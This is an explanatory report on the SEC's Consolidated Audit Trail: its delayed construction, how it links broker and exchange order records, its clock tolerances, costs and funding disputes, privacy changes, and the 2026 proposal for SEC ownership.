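The SEC also postponed its own analysis of costs and benefits. In 2010 it had estimated that the system would cost about $4 billion to create, mostly on the assumption that the industry would have to build everything from scratch. That estimate no longer fitted the looser rule, and the SEC decided it could not make a better one until it saw the SROs' detailed plan. This was a reasonable way to avoid guessing, but it meant the SROs had to settle a design before the SEC could judge whether the design was worth its cost.

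The bidding added to the delay. The SROs invited bids in early 2013, before finishing the plan, because their cost estimates depended on what builders could offer. After they said they needed more time, the SEC extended the plan's deadline twice, first to December 2013 and then to September 30, 2014. The SROs submitted the plan that day without having chosen a winner. The SEC published it for comment about nineteen months later, in April 2016, and approved it on November 15. The SROs picked Thesys in January 2017, nearly four years after inviting bids.

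### Competitors building a system together

The exchanges compete for orders, and each had its own systems and budget to protect. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) lists 27 SROs responsible for the audit trail. Judging by their names, 21 belong to four groups, Cboe, Nasdaq, NYSE and MIAX. That makes agreement easier than it would be among 27 unrelated organizations, but the four groups are direct rivals.

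FINRA warned about this arrangement from the start. With OATS, it had needed to change technical instructions regularly and promptly as brokers invented new ways of handling orders. Asquith thought this would be difficult and inefficient if many organizations had to agree on each change. She wanted a joint plan only for broad matters such as sharing costs and access to data, with FINRA making the day-to-day decisions. She wrote that building on OATS would probably save time "by a factor of years".

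FINRA stood to gain from that advice, as its rivals noticed. In 2010 it asked the SEC to let it extend OATS from Nasdaq-listed and over-the-counter shares to all exchange-listed stocks. Nasdaq objected that FINRA had timed the request to try to make OATS the default choice for the new audit trail, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Order Approving a Proposed Rule*. FINRA (2010) replied in October that it did not intend the extension to replace the SEC's project. Both could be right. FINRA had good reasons of its own to want data on more stocks, but by April 2011 Ketchum was offering FINRA as the builder of the audit trail and describing the extension as the first step.

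The SEC approved the extension, and FINRA put it into effect in 2011, roughly a year after requesting it. A single organization could evidently move much faster when changing a system it already ran, although the expanded OATS kept most of its old gaps.

The older audit trails also suggest that systems take longer to build when several organizations build them together. The SEC ordered FINRA's predecessor to create OATS in August 1996, and OATS began operating in March 1999, about two and a half years later. In September 2000 the SEC ordered four options exchanges to create COATS together, and they finished in 2005. The consolidated audit trail had many more owners and took twelve years from the adoption of Rule 613.

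Part of the difference comes from the size of the task. OATS began with about 3 million order events a day from some 600 firms, while the 2016 plan expected the consolidated audit trail to take in more than 58 billion records a day. The legal pressure also differed. OATS and COATS came out of enforcement settlements, so an organization that missed a deadline risked breaking the terms of its settlement. The SROs were under no such settlement for Rule 613.

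### Thesys and the missed start

Thesys, a trading-technology company, won the contract in January 2017 over finalists that included FINRA. The exchanges and FINRA were due to start sending it data on November 15, only ten months later. In 2011 FINRA was already processing data on about 80 percent of US stock trading. It still estimated that it would need a year from the plan's approval for its first phase, which mainly involved collecting data from the stock exchanges it did not already cover. Thesys had less time and had to build a system that was new to thousands of firms.

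Two days before the deadline, the SROs asked the SEC for another year. SEC chairman Jay Clayton did not agree to the delay, and the SROs missed the deadline. The exchanges and FINRA began sending data in November 2018, but the system still lacked some functions the plan required. In February 2019 the SROs replaced Thesys with FINRA.

Outsiders can only partly judge how much of the failure was Thesys's fault. It worked for a committee of competitors, on a timetable that experienced people had called unrealistic seven years earlier. FINRA's later progress suggests the choice of builder mattered. Brokers started reporting stock orders in June 2020, sixteen months after FINRA took over, even though the pandemic delayed the start by several weeks. In 2011 Ketchum had promised a full audit trail for stocks within 18 months of the plan's approval and FINRA's appointment.

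The comparison makes FINRA look somewhat better than it should. By 2019 the SROs had spent two years working out requirements with Thesys, so FINRA did not have to start from nothing. Its 2011 offer was also for a simpler system, which would have identified large traders but not ordinary retail customers. Choosing FINRA in 2011 would still have meant a long wait for a plan, because its 18 months would have started only after the SEC's approval. If the SROs had picked FINRA in January 2017 and it had kept to that estimate, the stock data would have been ready around the middle of 2018. By this rough calculation, choosing Thesys first added about two years.

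### The fear of data theft

Commenters have worried about security since the SEC first proposed the audit trail. The database would identify every investor in US stocks and record their orders, so a thief could use it to copy trading strategies or steal identities. The SEC responded in 2012 by requiring the SROs' plan to include stricter policies for protecting confidential information.

Concerns about data security became much more pressing in September 2017, two months before the exchanges' deadline. The credit bureau Equifax disclosed that hackers had taken the personal details of more than 140 million Americans. The same month, the SEC admitted that intruders had broken into EDGAR, its database of company filings. Exchanges, brokers and members of Congress could now ask why the SEC should have access to much more sensitive data. The SROs raised security concerns when they asked for a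 delay that November.

Security concerns are a weak explanation for that missed deadline, however, because the system was not ready. They better explain why it took so long to settle which customer details the database should contain. In March 2020 the SEC allowed the SROs to leave out individuals' social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. On April 20 it approved a schedule for brokers to start reporting in five phases. The exemption removed some of the data that brokers had been most reluctant to hand over, though it did not by itself make the phased reporting possible.

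### What lateness cost the SROs

For most of this period the SROs faced few consequences for being late. The SEC could have brought an enforcement case after November 2017, but no public case followed. Punishing the SROs would have been awkward, since the SEC relied on them to police the markets every day and needed their cooperation to finish the audit trail. A finished audit trail also brought an exchange new expenses and very little new revenue.

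The delays burdened brokers, who had to keep reporting to OATS until 2021 while preparing for its replacement. Asquith had predicted in 2010 that improving the old audit trails would be hard to justify while a new one was on the way. If so, each postponement left regulators relying for longer on records that nobody wanted to pay to improve.

In May 2020 the SEC amended the plan to add financial penalties for delays. It set four milestones, from the start of broker reporting in July 2020 to the completion of the whole system at the end of 2022. The SROs were paying for the construction and hoped to recover much of the money through fees on brokers. Under the amendment, they could collect those fees in full for each period only if they met its milestone on time, and the share they could collect shrank the later they were.

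The SROs met the first milestone, but not only because of the penalty. FINRA had been in charge for more than a year by then, and the SEC had approved the phased schedule a month before it adopted the milestones. However, the SEC had proposed the penalty in September 2019, so the SROs knew it was coming when they worked on the schedule.

FINRA retired OATS on September 1, 2021, after finding that its members were reporting effectively to the new system and that the data met its standards for accuracy and reliability. This is good evidence that the stock data had become usable, because FINRA then depended on it for its own surveillance. The SROs' July 2024 statement is weaker evidence, because they were vouching for their own work. The statement also came more than 18 months after the last milestone.

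### Whose delay it was

The SEC, the exchanges and the brokers have each tended to stress causes that lay with someone else. The SEC pointed to the SROs' missed deadlines and designed the 2020 milestones to correct them. FINRA blamed the decision to build a new system by committee. When the exchanges asked for more time, they cited security and the difficulty of the task. Brokers complained that the SEC had not explained what it needed and had underestimated how long they would take to prepare.

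The dates support part of each of these accounts. The SEC took just over two years to turn its proposal into a rule, the SROs then took a little longer to write their plan, and the SEC took another two years to approve it. Building the system took seven years and eight months, although the rule had allowed three years for the last small brokers to start reporting. The SROs and their first builder were responsible for much of that overrun, but the SEC had set the timetable after FINRA and Wells Fargo warned that a shorter version was unrealistic.

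Even if the SROs had met every deadline after the plan's approval, the last small brokers would not have begun reporting until November 2019, nine and a half years after the crash of May 6, 2010.

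## How the audit trail records and links an order

The consolidated audit trail stores an order as a series of short records, one for each thing that happens to it. Brokers report some of the records and exchanges report the rest. FINRA CAT, the FINRA subsidiary that runs the system for the SROs, then links them. The instructions for brokers alone, in the CAT NMS Plan's *CAT Reporting Technical Specifications for Industry Members* (2026), run to more than 400 pages. They define separate record types for receiving an order, sending it on, changing it, canceling it, trading, and allocating shares to customers' accounts after a trade.

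### One order, fourteen records

Ruth, an invented customer, asks her broker to buy 1,000 shares of a company for no more than $20 each. The broker sends an order for 600 shares to exchange X and an order for 400 to exchange Y. Exchange X finds a seller for 250. Ruth then reduces her order to 800 shares, so the broker cuts the order at exchange Y to 200. Nobody sells to her there, and a minute later she cancels the rest of the order. The table shows the records in simplified form.

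| No. | Reported by | Event | Shares | Identifiers in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broker | New order | 1,000 | Order B1, account F7 |
| 2 | Broker | Route to exchange X | 600 | B1, route R1 |
| 3 | Exchange X | Order accepted | 600 | R1, order X1 |
| 4 | Broker | Route to exchange Y | 400 | B1, route R2 |
| 5 | Exchange Y | Order accepted | 400 | R2, order Y1 |
| 6 | Exchange X | Trade at $20 | 250 | X1 |
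| 7 | Broker | Order modified | 1,000 to 800 | B1 |
| 8 | Broker | Route to exchange Y modified | 400 to 200 | B1, R2, new route R3 |
| 9 | Exchange Y | Order modified | 400 to 200 | R3, Y1 |
| 10 | Broker | Order canceled | 550 | B1 |
| 11 | Broker | Route to exchange X canceled | 350 | B1, R1 |
| 12 | Exchange X | Order canceled | 350 | X1 |
| 13 | Broker | Route to exchange Y canceled | 200 | B1, R3 |
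| 14 | Exchange Y | Order canceled | 200 | Y1 |

Ruth ends up with 250 shares, and the system holds eight records from her broker and six from the exchanges. The records also give times and the order's terms, such as its price. The blue sheets would show only the purchase of 250 shares.

Many real orders are more complicated. A large broker also reports when one of its desks passes an order to another, or when it splits an order into smaller "child" orders. The CAT NMS Plan's companion guide, *CAT Industry Member Reporting Scenarios* (2025), covers different cases, starting with a firm that sends its own order to an exchange.

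### The daisy chain

No single identifier appears in all fourteen records. In 2010 the SEC proposed that every record of an order carry the same identifier. It dropped this requirement in the final rule of 2012 and only required the central database to link the records once it had them all. Brokers and exchanges could therefore keep their own numbering.

FINRA CAT links records that share an identifier, a method the SROs' plan calls a "daisy chain approach". Records 1 and 2 both contain B1, so they belong to the same order. Records 2 and 3 both contain R1, and record 3 also contains X1, the number exchange X gives the order. The trade in record 6 contains only X1, but a regulator can follow X1 back to R1, R1 back to B1, and B1 back to account F7. When FINRA CAT has matched all fourteen records, it gives each of them the same CAT-Order-ID, so a regulator can retrieve the whole order lifecycle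 with one search.

One wrong character can break the link between an order's records. If exchange X reported R7 instead of R1, records 3, 6 and 12 would still match one another, because they all contain X1. But the regulator would find a trade with no customer behind it and, separately, a 600-share order from Ruth's broker that never seemed to arrive. To catch mistakes, FINRA CAT checks each file, then the individual records in it, and finally the links between records from different firms. It sends the errors back to the firms to correct.

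The audit trail can catch a mistake like this because the broker's record of sending an order has to match the exchange's record of receiving it. Reporting everything twice is expensive, however, and the FIA Principal Traders Group, which represents trading firms, has urged the SEC to eliminate "duplicative reporting of orders and cancellations sent to exchanges". The SEC asked for comments on one-sided reporting in its 2026 review of the audit trail. In Ruth's case, this could remove the five records in which her broker sends, changes or cancels an order at an exchange. The exchanges would then have to include B1 in their own records, or nobody could connect their trades to her.

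The SEC has already accepted one-sided reporting for some details. A firm can set up its connection to an exchange so that the same instruction, such as not to route the order elsewhere, applies to every order it sends. Since January 2026, only the recipient has had to report such settings.

### From an account to a name

F7 is a Firm Designated ID, a lasting identifier that a broker chooses for each account. For a customer's account, it cannot be the actual account number. If Ruth also has an account with another broker, that broker might identify it as K22. The CAT Customer ID links the two accounts.

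Both brokers use the same method to convert Ruth's social security number into a code, so their codes match. They send only the code to an isolated part of the system. The system then converts it again to make her CAT Customer ID, say 555, and links both F7 and K22 to that ID. An investigator who notices odd orders from F7 can also find K22 and see whether Ruth was placing large sell orders through one broker while buying through the other, which the older audit trails could not show.

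The method is less reliable for foreign customers. Someone who shows a passport to one broker and a different government document to another may get two CAT Customer IDs. The SEC has acknowledged that this could make it harder to see all of that person's trading.

In 2025 the SROs asked for comments on abolishing the customer IDs to save money. Brokers worried that regulators would send them more requests for information instead, and the NYSE told the SEC that its exchanges needed the IDs for their regulatory work. The SEC kept the IDs but approved a cheaper way to generate them, according to an article on Mondaq.

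In January 2026, the SEC stopped requiring the system to hold Ruth's name. To identify her, a regulator looks up 555, finds F7 and K22, and asks the two brokers who owns those accounts. The request is manual and can be as simple as an email. The blue-sheet system also supplies names, but it does not use Firm Designated IDs or CAT Customer IDs, so a regulator cannot look up 555 there. Brokers have ten business days to answer a blue-sheet request.

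Brokers' groups have suggested an automated system that would return a customer's details when a regulator submits a Firm Designated ID. FINRA is considering how to build one, but in 2026 the SEC was still asking who should own and pay for it. For now, investigators can study a customer's trading across many brokers, but they see the customer only as a number and rely on the brokers to identify the person.

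### Which order came first

Each record's timestamp is only as accurate as the clock that produced it. Under the OATS rules, a firm's clock could differ by up to one second from the official time kept by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). FINRA's *OATS Clock Synchronization FAQ* included three errors in that limit: the time provider's difference from NIST, the delay in sending the time to the firm, and the drift of the firm's clock.

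In 2016 the SEC approved a clock tolerance of 50 milliseconds, as Markets Media's *SEC Tightens Clock-Sync Mandate* (2016) reported. According to Interactive Brokers' *Clock Synchronization Attestation*, this limit does not apply to clocks a firm uses only for manual orders or for the time of allocations. Exchanges must stay within 100 microseconds, or a tenth of a millisecond, according to Greyware, which sells timekeeping software.

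Jock Percy, chief executive of the technology company Perseus, told Markets Media that 50 milliseconds was precise enough to help regulators "root out disruptive trading". That precision is enough to show a pattern that lasts for seconds, but often not enough to show which of two firms acted first.

For example, firm A records that it sent an order at 10:00:00.030, and firm B records that it sent one at 10:00:00.090. Both clocks are within the 50-millisecond tolerance.

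| | Recorded time | Earliest possible true time | Latest possible true time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 10:00:00.030 | 9:59:59.980 | 10:00:00.080 |
| Firm B | 10:00:00.090 | 10:00:00.040 | 10:00:00.140 |

Firm A appears to have sent its order 60 milliseconds before Firm B. But if A's clock was 50 milliseconds slow and B's was 50 milliseconds fast, A really sent its order at 10:00:00.080 and B sent its order at 10:00:00.040, 40 milliseconds before A. Both firms have followed the rules, but their records cannot show which order was sent first.

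The sequence is certain only if the recorded times differ by more than the two tolerances added together:

|time A − time B| > tolerance A + tolerance B

Timestamps from two brokers must differ by more than 100 milliseconds before regulators can be sure which event happened first. The threshold is 50.1 milliseconds for a broker and an exchange, and 0.2 milliseconds for two exchanges. Under the old rule, it was two seconds for any two firms.

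An exchange's more accurate clock can sometimes show which order was sent first. If exchange X recorded the arrival of A's order at 10:00:00.035, A must have sent it by 10:00:00.0351. B could not have sent its own order that early, so A was first. If A's order arrived at 10:00:00.060, it would still be unclear which was sent first.

The links between records also help investigators establish the sequence of events. If a broker's clock runs ahead, the broker may appear to have sent an order after the exchange received it, but the links show that both records belong to the same order, so the broker must have sent it first. Unrelated orders are harder to sequence. Investigators may want to know whether one firm canceled its bids because another had begun to sell, and high-frequency firms can react in much less than 100 milliseconds.

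### From the trade to the finished lifecycle

The SEC proposed a real-time audit trail in 2010, but the system that exists takes until the sixth trading day after a trade to deliver its finished data. The table applies the deadlines in force in 2026 to Thursday, May 6, 2010, as if the system had existed then. All times are Eastern.

| Day | What the firms and FINRA CAT must do | What a regulator can see |
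|---|---|---|
| Thursday, May 6 | Firms record their orders | Market prices and other data feeds, but no audit trail data that anyone has to supply yet |
| Friday, May 7 | Firms report by 8 a.m., and FINRA CAT tells them about errors by noon | Raw records, if FINRA CAT releases them early |
| Monday, May 10 | FINRA CAT releases the raw records before 8 a.m. | Raw records without finished links |
| Tuesday, May 11 | Firms send corrections by 8 a.m. | Raw records, and provisional links on request |
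| Thursday, May 13 (the fifth trading day) | FINRA CAT continues linking | Raw records, and provisional links on request |
| Friday, May 14 | FINRA CAT releases corrected and linked records by 8 a.m. | Complete order lifecycles |

On the day of a crash, regulators still depend on other sources. One is the SEC's MIDAS tool, which collects public and exchange data feeds for stocks. MIDAS can help show what happened to prices and quotes, but regulators cannot use it to trace an order from the customer to the trade.

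Some records arrive later than the table suggests because a broker's reporting day ends at 4:15 p.m. An order that a broker receives at 4:30 p.m. on a Monday belongs to Tuesday's reporting day, so the report is due at 8 a.m. on Wednesday, almost 40 hours later.

Until the autumn of 2025, FINRA CAT had to supply provisional links by 9 p.m. on the day after a trade and final links by 8 a.m. on the fifth day, according to the law firm Katten's *Declawing The CAT* (2025). To save money, the SEC then stopped requiring FINRA CAT to deliver provisional links routinely, though regulators could still request them. The SEC made this change permanent in March 2026, and final links are now due on the sixth day. The SROs had wanted to let only senior SEC officers request provisional links, but the SEC allowed all its authorized staff and the SROs' own regulatory users to do so.

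The slower timetable probably matters little after a crash, because regulators can ask for provisional links at once. Even on this timetable, the SEC's staff would have had linked stock records four days before they published their preliminary report on the May 6 crash. The slower timetable matters more for routine surveillance, because regulators cannot make a special request about misconduct they haven't noticed.

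The SROs also asked for comments on finishing the links in two days instead of four, which would have given brokers less time to correct mistakes. Brokers' groups objected that this would raise their compliance costs and could make the data less accurate.

### Volume and errors

The 2016 plan expected 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year. According to figures the SEC cited in its review, the system took in 109 trillion events in 2022, 116 trillion in 2023 and 154 trillion in 2024. The 2024 total is about 611 billion events per trading day, more than ten times what the plan expected.

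Options quotes probably account for much of the excess. A company can have hundreds of options on its shares, and when the share price moves, market makers may update their quotes for all of them. By the SEC staff's count, the median number of options quotes per day rose from about 8.8 billion in January 2017 to about 243.8 billion in March 2025.

At this volume, even a low error rate produces many errors. If the 2024 events had contained errors at the 2010 OATS rate of about one in 700, there would have been roughly 870 million errors a day. This figure only illustrates the scale, because OATS took in a different mix of records and the current system has its own checks.

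The error rate also depends on whether one counts records or whole lifecycles. If one record in 700 has an error and errors occur independently, a fourteen-record lifecycle like Ruth's has about a 2 percent chance of containing at least one error. The rate will also be higher before corrections than after them.

The SEC had not settled these questions by 2026. In its review, it asked whether the audit trail should have to meet a specified error rate, and how to calculate one. It also asked whether the data was accurate and reliable enough to replace the trading records in the blue sheets. Its questions show that regulators had not yet agreed on a test for the data, but they are not evidence that the data is poor, since FINRA had trusted the stock data enough to retire OATS in 2021.

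FINRA CAT used to rebuild order lifecycles when missing records arrived after the deadline. The 2026 changes ended this for records that arrive after the final links are complete. Regulators can still study these records, but they may have to connect them to the rest of the order themselves. Under the current timetable, many of the 50 million late OATS events from May 6, 2010 might have arrived in time for the final links, but any that did not would have left gaps in the record.

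### What the system leaves out

The audit trail does not cover bonds, whose trades brokers report to other systems. It also omits some activity in stocks and options:

- Traders on exchange floors do not have to report what they say aloud until July 31, 2030.
- Since January 2026, firms have not had to report certain electronic replies to requests for a price, if the firm that replied must take another step before a trade can happen.
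- Under the March 2026 changes, firms no longer have to report messages that the recipient rejected. These could have been useful after a software failure, since a faulty program may send many orders that an exchange refuses.

Some orders in the system have no link to the customer. A broker may combine several customers' orders into one larger order, called a representative order. If the software that takes customers' orders has no direct connection to the software that trades them, the broker does not have to report the link until January 1, 2028. Without the link, an investigator can see the large order and the customers' orders but may be unable to tell which belong together.

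Futures are a much larger omission. The audit trail covers only securities, so it would still not include the E-mini order book of May 6. The missing E-mini records would include the large fund's sales, the high-frequency firms' trades, Sarao's orders, and the bids that disappeared before the five-second pause.

The audit trail would also contain only half of many trades that connected the two markets. When an arbitrageur bought one E-mini and sold 500 SPY shares against it, the audit trail would record the sale but not the purchase of the contract. That sale could look like one by an investor who expected prices to fall. To tell the two apart, investigators would have to get the arbitrageur's name from a broker, find the matching futures account in CME's records, and compare the times of the trades. The CAT Customer ID would not help them find that account, because it covers only accounts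 in the audit trail.

The omission would have hindered the investigation of the futures market less, since CME already had every E-mini order in one place. But investigators would still have had to combine the stock and futures records themselves.

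## Who pays for the audit trail, who controls it and whose data it holds

When the SEC approved the plan for the consolidated audit trail in 2016, it expected the system to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The SROs approved a 2025 budget of more than $248 million, according to the SEC's April 2026 concept release, which asked for comments on possible changes. The rising cost led to two lawsuits over who should pay, and some of the cost-cutting measures that followed reduced what regulators can see in the data.

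### Why costs rose

The SEC had estimated that the system would cost at most $65 million to build. By the end of 2022, construction had cost $518 million and the system was still incomplete, Judge Brasher (2025) wrote in *American Securities Association v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit.

Running costs also grew quickly. In *Statement On Consolidated Audit Trail Revised Funding Model*, SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda (2023) quoted a comment letter that put the increases over three years at 73.2, 27.3 and 27.0 percent, which together make the system 2.8 times as expensive to run.

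The SEC attributes part of the growth to heavier trading, which creates more data to store and process. The 2016 estimate works out at about $3.82 per million records. Dividing the 2025 budget by the 154 trillion events of 2024 gives about $1.61 per million. By this rough measure, the cost per record fell by more than half, but there were over ten times as many records as planned. Computing generally became cheaper in those years, so the lower unit cost does not prove that the SROs ran the system efficiently.

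### What the savings removed

In December 2025 the SROs approved a budget of about $156 million for 2026, 37 percent less than the original 2025 budget. When it announced a planned overhaul in November, the SEC (2026) said its changes had helped cut projected annual costs by over $100 million. The two budgets differ by only about $92 million, but the SEC may have been comparing with what costs would have been if they had kept rising.

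Most of the changes give regulators less information or delay it. Regulators wait a day longer for final links and have to ask for provisional ones. Some order lifecycles stay incomplete, and regulators no longer see customers' names or the orders that an exchange rejected.

Storage is another expense. Uyeda asked in 2023 whether the SEC could save money by reconsidering its requirements on storage and speed of access. In its 2026 concept release, the SEC asked whether to streamline storage further, according to Mondaq's *The CAT's Ninth Life*. Keeping records for a shorter time is riskier than linking them more slowly, because a regulator can wait an extra day for linked data but can't study an order after every copy of it is gone. A retention period of three or four years would have been too short for the case against Navinder Sarao, which took nearly five.

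In March 2026 the SEC also approved a cap on the system's total spending, but the SROs still decide how to spend the money under that cap.

### Who has a vote

An Operating Committee of the SROs sets the audit trail's budget. Each SRO has one vote, and decisions need either a simple or a two-thirds majority. The four large exchange groups together hold 21 of the 27 votes, more than the 18 needed for a two-thirds majority.

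The SROs use different voting rules for another system they run together, the joint plan for consolidated stock-market data. Each exchange group gets one vote on that plan, and a second if it handles more than 15 percent of trading. If the audit trail used the same rules, the four groups would start with four of its ten votes, plus any extra votes for their market share. The trading firm Citadel Securities urged the SEC in 2023 to change the audit trail's voting structure, and the SEC asked about doing so in April 2026.

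Brokers have no vote. Their representatives sit on an Advisory Committee and may attend the SROs' meetings, but the SROs can vote to meet without them. Citadel complained that the committee's advice can be, and has been, "completely ignored".

The SEC cannot easily solve this by giving brokers a vote, because in 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the law lets only SROs vote on the operating committee of a national market system plan. The ruling makes the existing arrangement harder to reform and strengthens the case for replacing it.

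### The 2023 funding order

The SROs paid the full cost of the audit trail from 2012 until a funding model took effect, according to the CAT NMS Plan's *How is the cost of the CAT being funded?*. The 2016 plan had called for brokers to pay part of it but did not specify how much. Trading venues were to pay according to their market share and brokers according to the number of messages they sent.

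In September 2023 the SEC approved a new funding model, the fifth the SROs had proposed. For each trade, it split the audit trail's costs equally between the SRO, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, had argued that brokers should pay half instead of two-thirds, because the exchanges were equally responsible for the complexity of trading. In *Statement On CAT Funding*, the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler (2023), called the split an "important but narrow issue". Uyeda and another commissioner, Hester Peirce, voted against the model.

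The order also let an SRO recover its own third from its members. The SEC calculated that brokers would bear 77 percent of the cost if only FINRA did this, and all of it if every exchange did too. Peirce objected that nobody with "financial skin in the game" would set or review the budget.

Citadel Securities and the American Securities Association, a trade group for financial firms, challenged the order in the Eleventh Circuit. In July 2025 the court vacated it, for three reasons:

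- The SEC's earlier decisions had required both SROs and brokers to pay. The new order allowed brokers to end up paying everything, and the SEC had not explained the change.
- The SEC had not properly considered how this would affect spending. SROs that could pass on the whole cost would have little reason to keep it down.
- The SEC had relied on its economic analysis from 2016, although costs had since multiplied and the method of sharing them had changed.

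The SEC argued that it could protect brokers by reviewing each new fee. The court found this insufficient because self-regulatory organizations' fees take effect when filed, and the SEC reviews one organization's costs at a time. Nobody can challenge the SEC in court if it decides not to start a review.

When the court ruled, only FINRA had used the provision, to recover about $4.4 million in past costs. Judge Brasher acknowledged this and said it was a close call whether to vacate the order or send it back to the SEC without vacating it. The concern about incentives was still sound, since the SROs set a budget that brokers could end up paying in full.

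The court delayed the effect of its decision until 60 days after its formal mandate. It did not decide whether the audit trail itself was lawful.

Data collection continued, and the SROs paid for it from reserves they had built up under the vacated order. Citadel asked the SEC in January 2026 to restrict such reserves. The SEC agreed that the issue was important but declined to write a rule immediately. It later said that the court's decision had not prohibited the SROs from using the reserves.

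### The interim fee on one trade

On March 16, 2026, the SEC approved another funding model, which still splits the cost into thirds. SROs may no longer create a fee that directly passes their third on to members. They can still recover regulatory costs through other fees, subject to SEC review.

The fee depends on the number of shares traded, with options contracts converted into an equivalent number of shares. In simplified form, each of the three parties pays:

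fee = shares in the trade × (annual cost ÷ shares expected to trade in the year) ÷ 3

If the annual cost is $156 million and 5.2 trillion equivalent shares (an invented figure) trade in the year, the total fee is $0.00003 per share. Ruth, the invented customer whose order produced fourteen records, bought 250 shares at $20 on exchange X, so the fee for her $5,000 trade is three-quarters of a cent. The table's comparison with the 2023 order is based on the assumption that an exchange would have passed its fee on equally to the two brokers.

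| Party | 2023 order, with the exchange's fee passed on | March 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's broker | 0.375 cents | 0.25 cents |
| Seller's broker | 0.375 cents | 0.25 cents |
| Exchange X | 0 | 0.25 cents |

The amounts matter only to firms that trade heavily. At this rate, a market maker that traded 500 billion shares a year would pay $5 million. Brokers can pass the cost on to customers, so Ruth may pay some of it.

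Under the formula, a firm's fees do not depend on how many records it adds to the database. Ruth's broker pays the same whether her order produces four records or fourteen, and a market maker pays nothing for a quote that never leads to a trade. Charging by the message would encourage firms to send fewer quotes, but it would also make it more expensive for market makers to keep their prices up to date. The SEC has asked whether fees should reflect the burden each firm places on the system, and whether firms should pay extra for late reports.

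Brokers are also paying for past construction of the system. The Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe EDGX Exchange, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2026) describes a fee on buyers' and sellers' brokers for costs from before 2022. The SROs had lent the money for this work to CAT LLC, the company through which they own the system. They cover their own share by forgiving part of those loans.

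On March 24, eight days after the SEC approved the interim model, the American Securities Association and others challenged it in the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10936). The SEC's April release mentions the challenge but no ruling. Even if the court upholds the model, the SROs cannot bill brokers for the audit trail after March 31, 2028.

### The legal and privacy objections

Opponents also question whether the SEC had the authority to order the audit trail. Citadel Securities (2025) relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. It argued that the doctrine applies to the audit trail, which it called a multi-billion-dollar system, and wrote that the SEC had conceded it had no express authorization. It also argued that the SEC had unlawfully avoided Congress's control of spending by leaving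 others to fund the system.

The SEC replies that the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 already gives it the authority. Section 17 lets it require exchanges and brokers to keep records and hand them over when this is "necessary or appropriate in the public interest". The SEC also cites section 11A, which covers the national market system. Regulators have collected customers' trading records through the blue sheets for decades. A blue-sheet request covers only the trades a regulator wants to examine, while the audit trail collects everyone's orders every day.

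The privacy objection is partly about this difference. SIFMA's Ellen Greene warned in 2023 that the finished system would be the largest database of retail and institutional trading data ever created. Conservative critics consider it invasive, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*. Project 2025, a conservative policy manifesto, called for abolishing the audit trail. Its contributors included Paul Atkins, who later became SEC chairman.

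Critics can argue that collecting people's financial records without any reason to suspect them violates the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The usual reply relies on *United States v. Miller* (1976), in which the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not protect a customer's records held by his bank. The Court limited that reasoning in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), ruling that police generally need a warrant to get a long history of a phone's locations. The content of a complete record of someone's trades resembles that of bank records, but its scale is closer to that of a location history.

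In Texas, Davidson and other plaintiffs brought a class action challenging the audit trail, including the SEC's authority to require it. In February 2026 the judge granted the SEC's request to keep the case on hold until July 15.

Defenders of the audit trail point to its uses. Gensler said SEC staff had used the data to analyze insider trading and for their 2021 report on trading in GameStop, a video game retailer whose share price had soared. The SEC has also cited the data in prosecuting an alleged $47 million front-running scheme (front-running is trading ahead of another investor's large order). These examples show that linked orders are useful to investigators, but not that the database also had to contain names and addresses.

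### Removing personal information

The SEC removed personal information in three steps.

| Date | What the SROs could leave out |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Individuals' social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers |
| February 2025 | US individuals' names, addresses and years of birth |
| January 2026 | Names and addresses of foreign individuals, companies and authorized traders, birth years where they applied, and employer identification numbers |

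The first two steps were conditional exemptions. The January 2026 order made them permanent and let the SROs delete personal details they had already collected.

The changes address the risk of theft better than the objection to surveillance. A thief who copied the database would now find trades under code numbers instead of names. The trades could still be valuable, since they might reveal a fund's strategy, and someone with other information might work out whose they were. But the government can still identify a customer by asking the broker.

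Investigators who start from suspicious trades can still get a name from the broker, but starting from a name is harder. Suppose someone reports that a company's finance director has been trading its shares before announcements. An investigator can no longer search the audit trail for the director and must first find out which brokers he uses. If his sister made the trades, a shared address might once have connected the two accounts, but the audit trail no longer contains addresses.

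The SEC acknowledged in its concept release that regulators have had to keep using older sources, including the blue sheets, because the audit trail lacks this information. Brokers must therefore maintain the blue-sheet system too, which reduces the savings.

Missing names would matter much less in investigating a crash like the one in 2010. Investigators could still separate customers who mainly sold from those who bought and resold within minutes, and ask for the names of only the largest.

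### The proposal to put the SEC in charge

In its April 2026 concept release, the SEC asked whether regulators still needed the audit trail and whether the SEC itself should own and run it. Roland (2026) reported in *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says* that the SEC received hundreds of comments. FINRA (2026) agreed that the audit trail's governance and funding "merit revisiting". Atkins announced in August that he wanted to restructure the system, and by late October the SEC had told the White House about a planned rule, according to *SEC Advances Plans To Alter Market Surveillance Tool* (Corso, 2026).

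On November 20, 2026, the SEC published its proposal to rescind Rule 613, the 2012 rule that required the audit trail, and replace it with Rule 17a-26. Exchanges, FINRA and brokers would report directly to the SEC or to an organization it chose. The SEC would keep the existing database and take over its ownership and operation from the SROs, which numbered 29 by then.

Reporting itself would change little. Firms would send substantially the same information, probably in the same format, and the system would go on linking orders as before, according to the National Law Review. The proposed rule would also:

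- limit use of the data to authorized regulatory staff, for regulatory purposes;
- make existing exemptions part of the rule;
- require firms to correct errors and review their written correction procedures at least once a year, replacing the current compliance thresholds for the whole system and for each firm;
- require firms to keep records of what they report for at least three years, with the first two years' records easily accessible.

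The SEC's proposal would keep the 50-millisecond limit for most clocks, with one second allowed for clocks used only for manual orders or allocations. Firms would check their clocks before the market opened and again during the day, and keep the results for at least three years, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Some clock requirements would apply to SROs for the first time.

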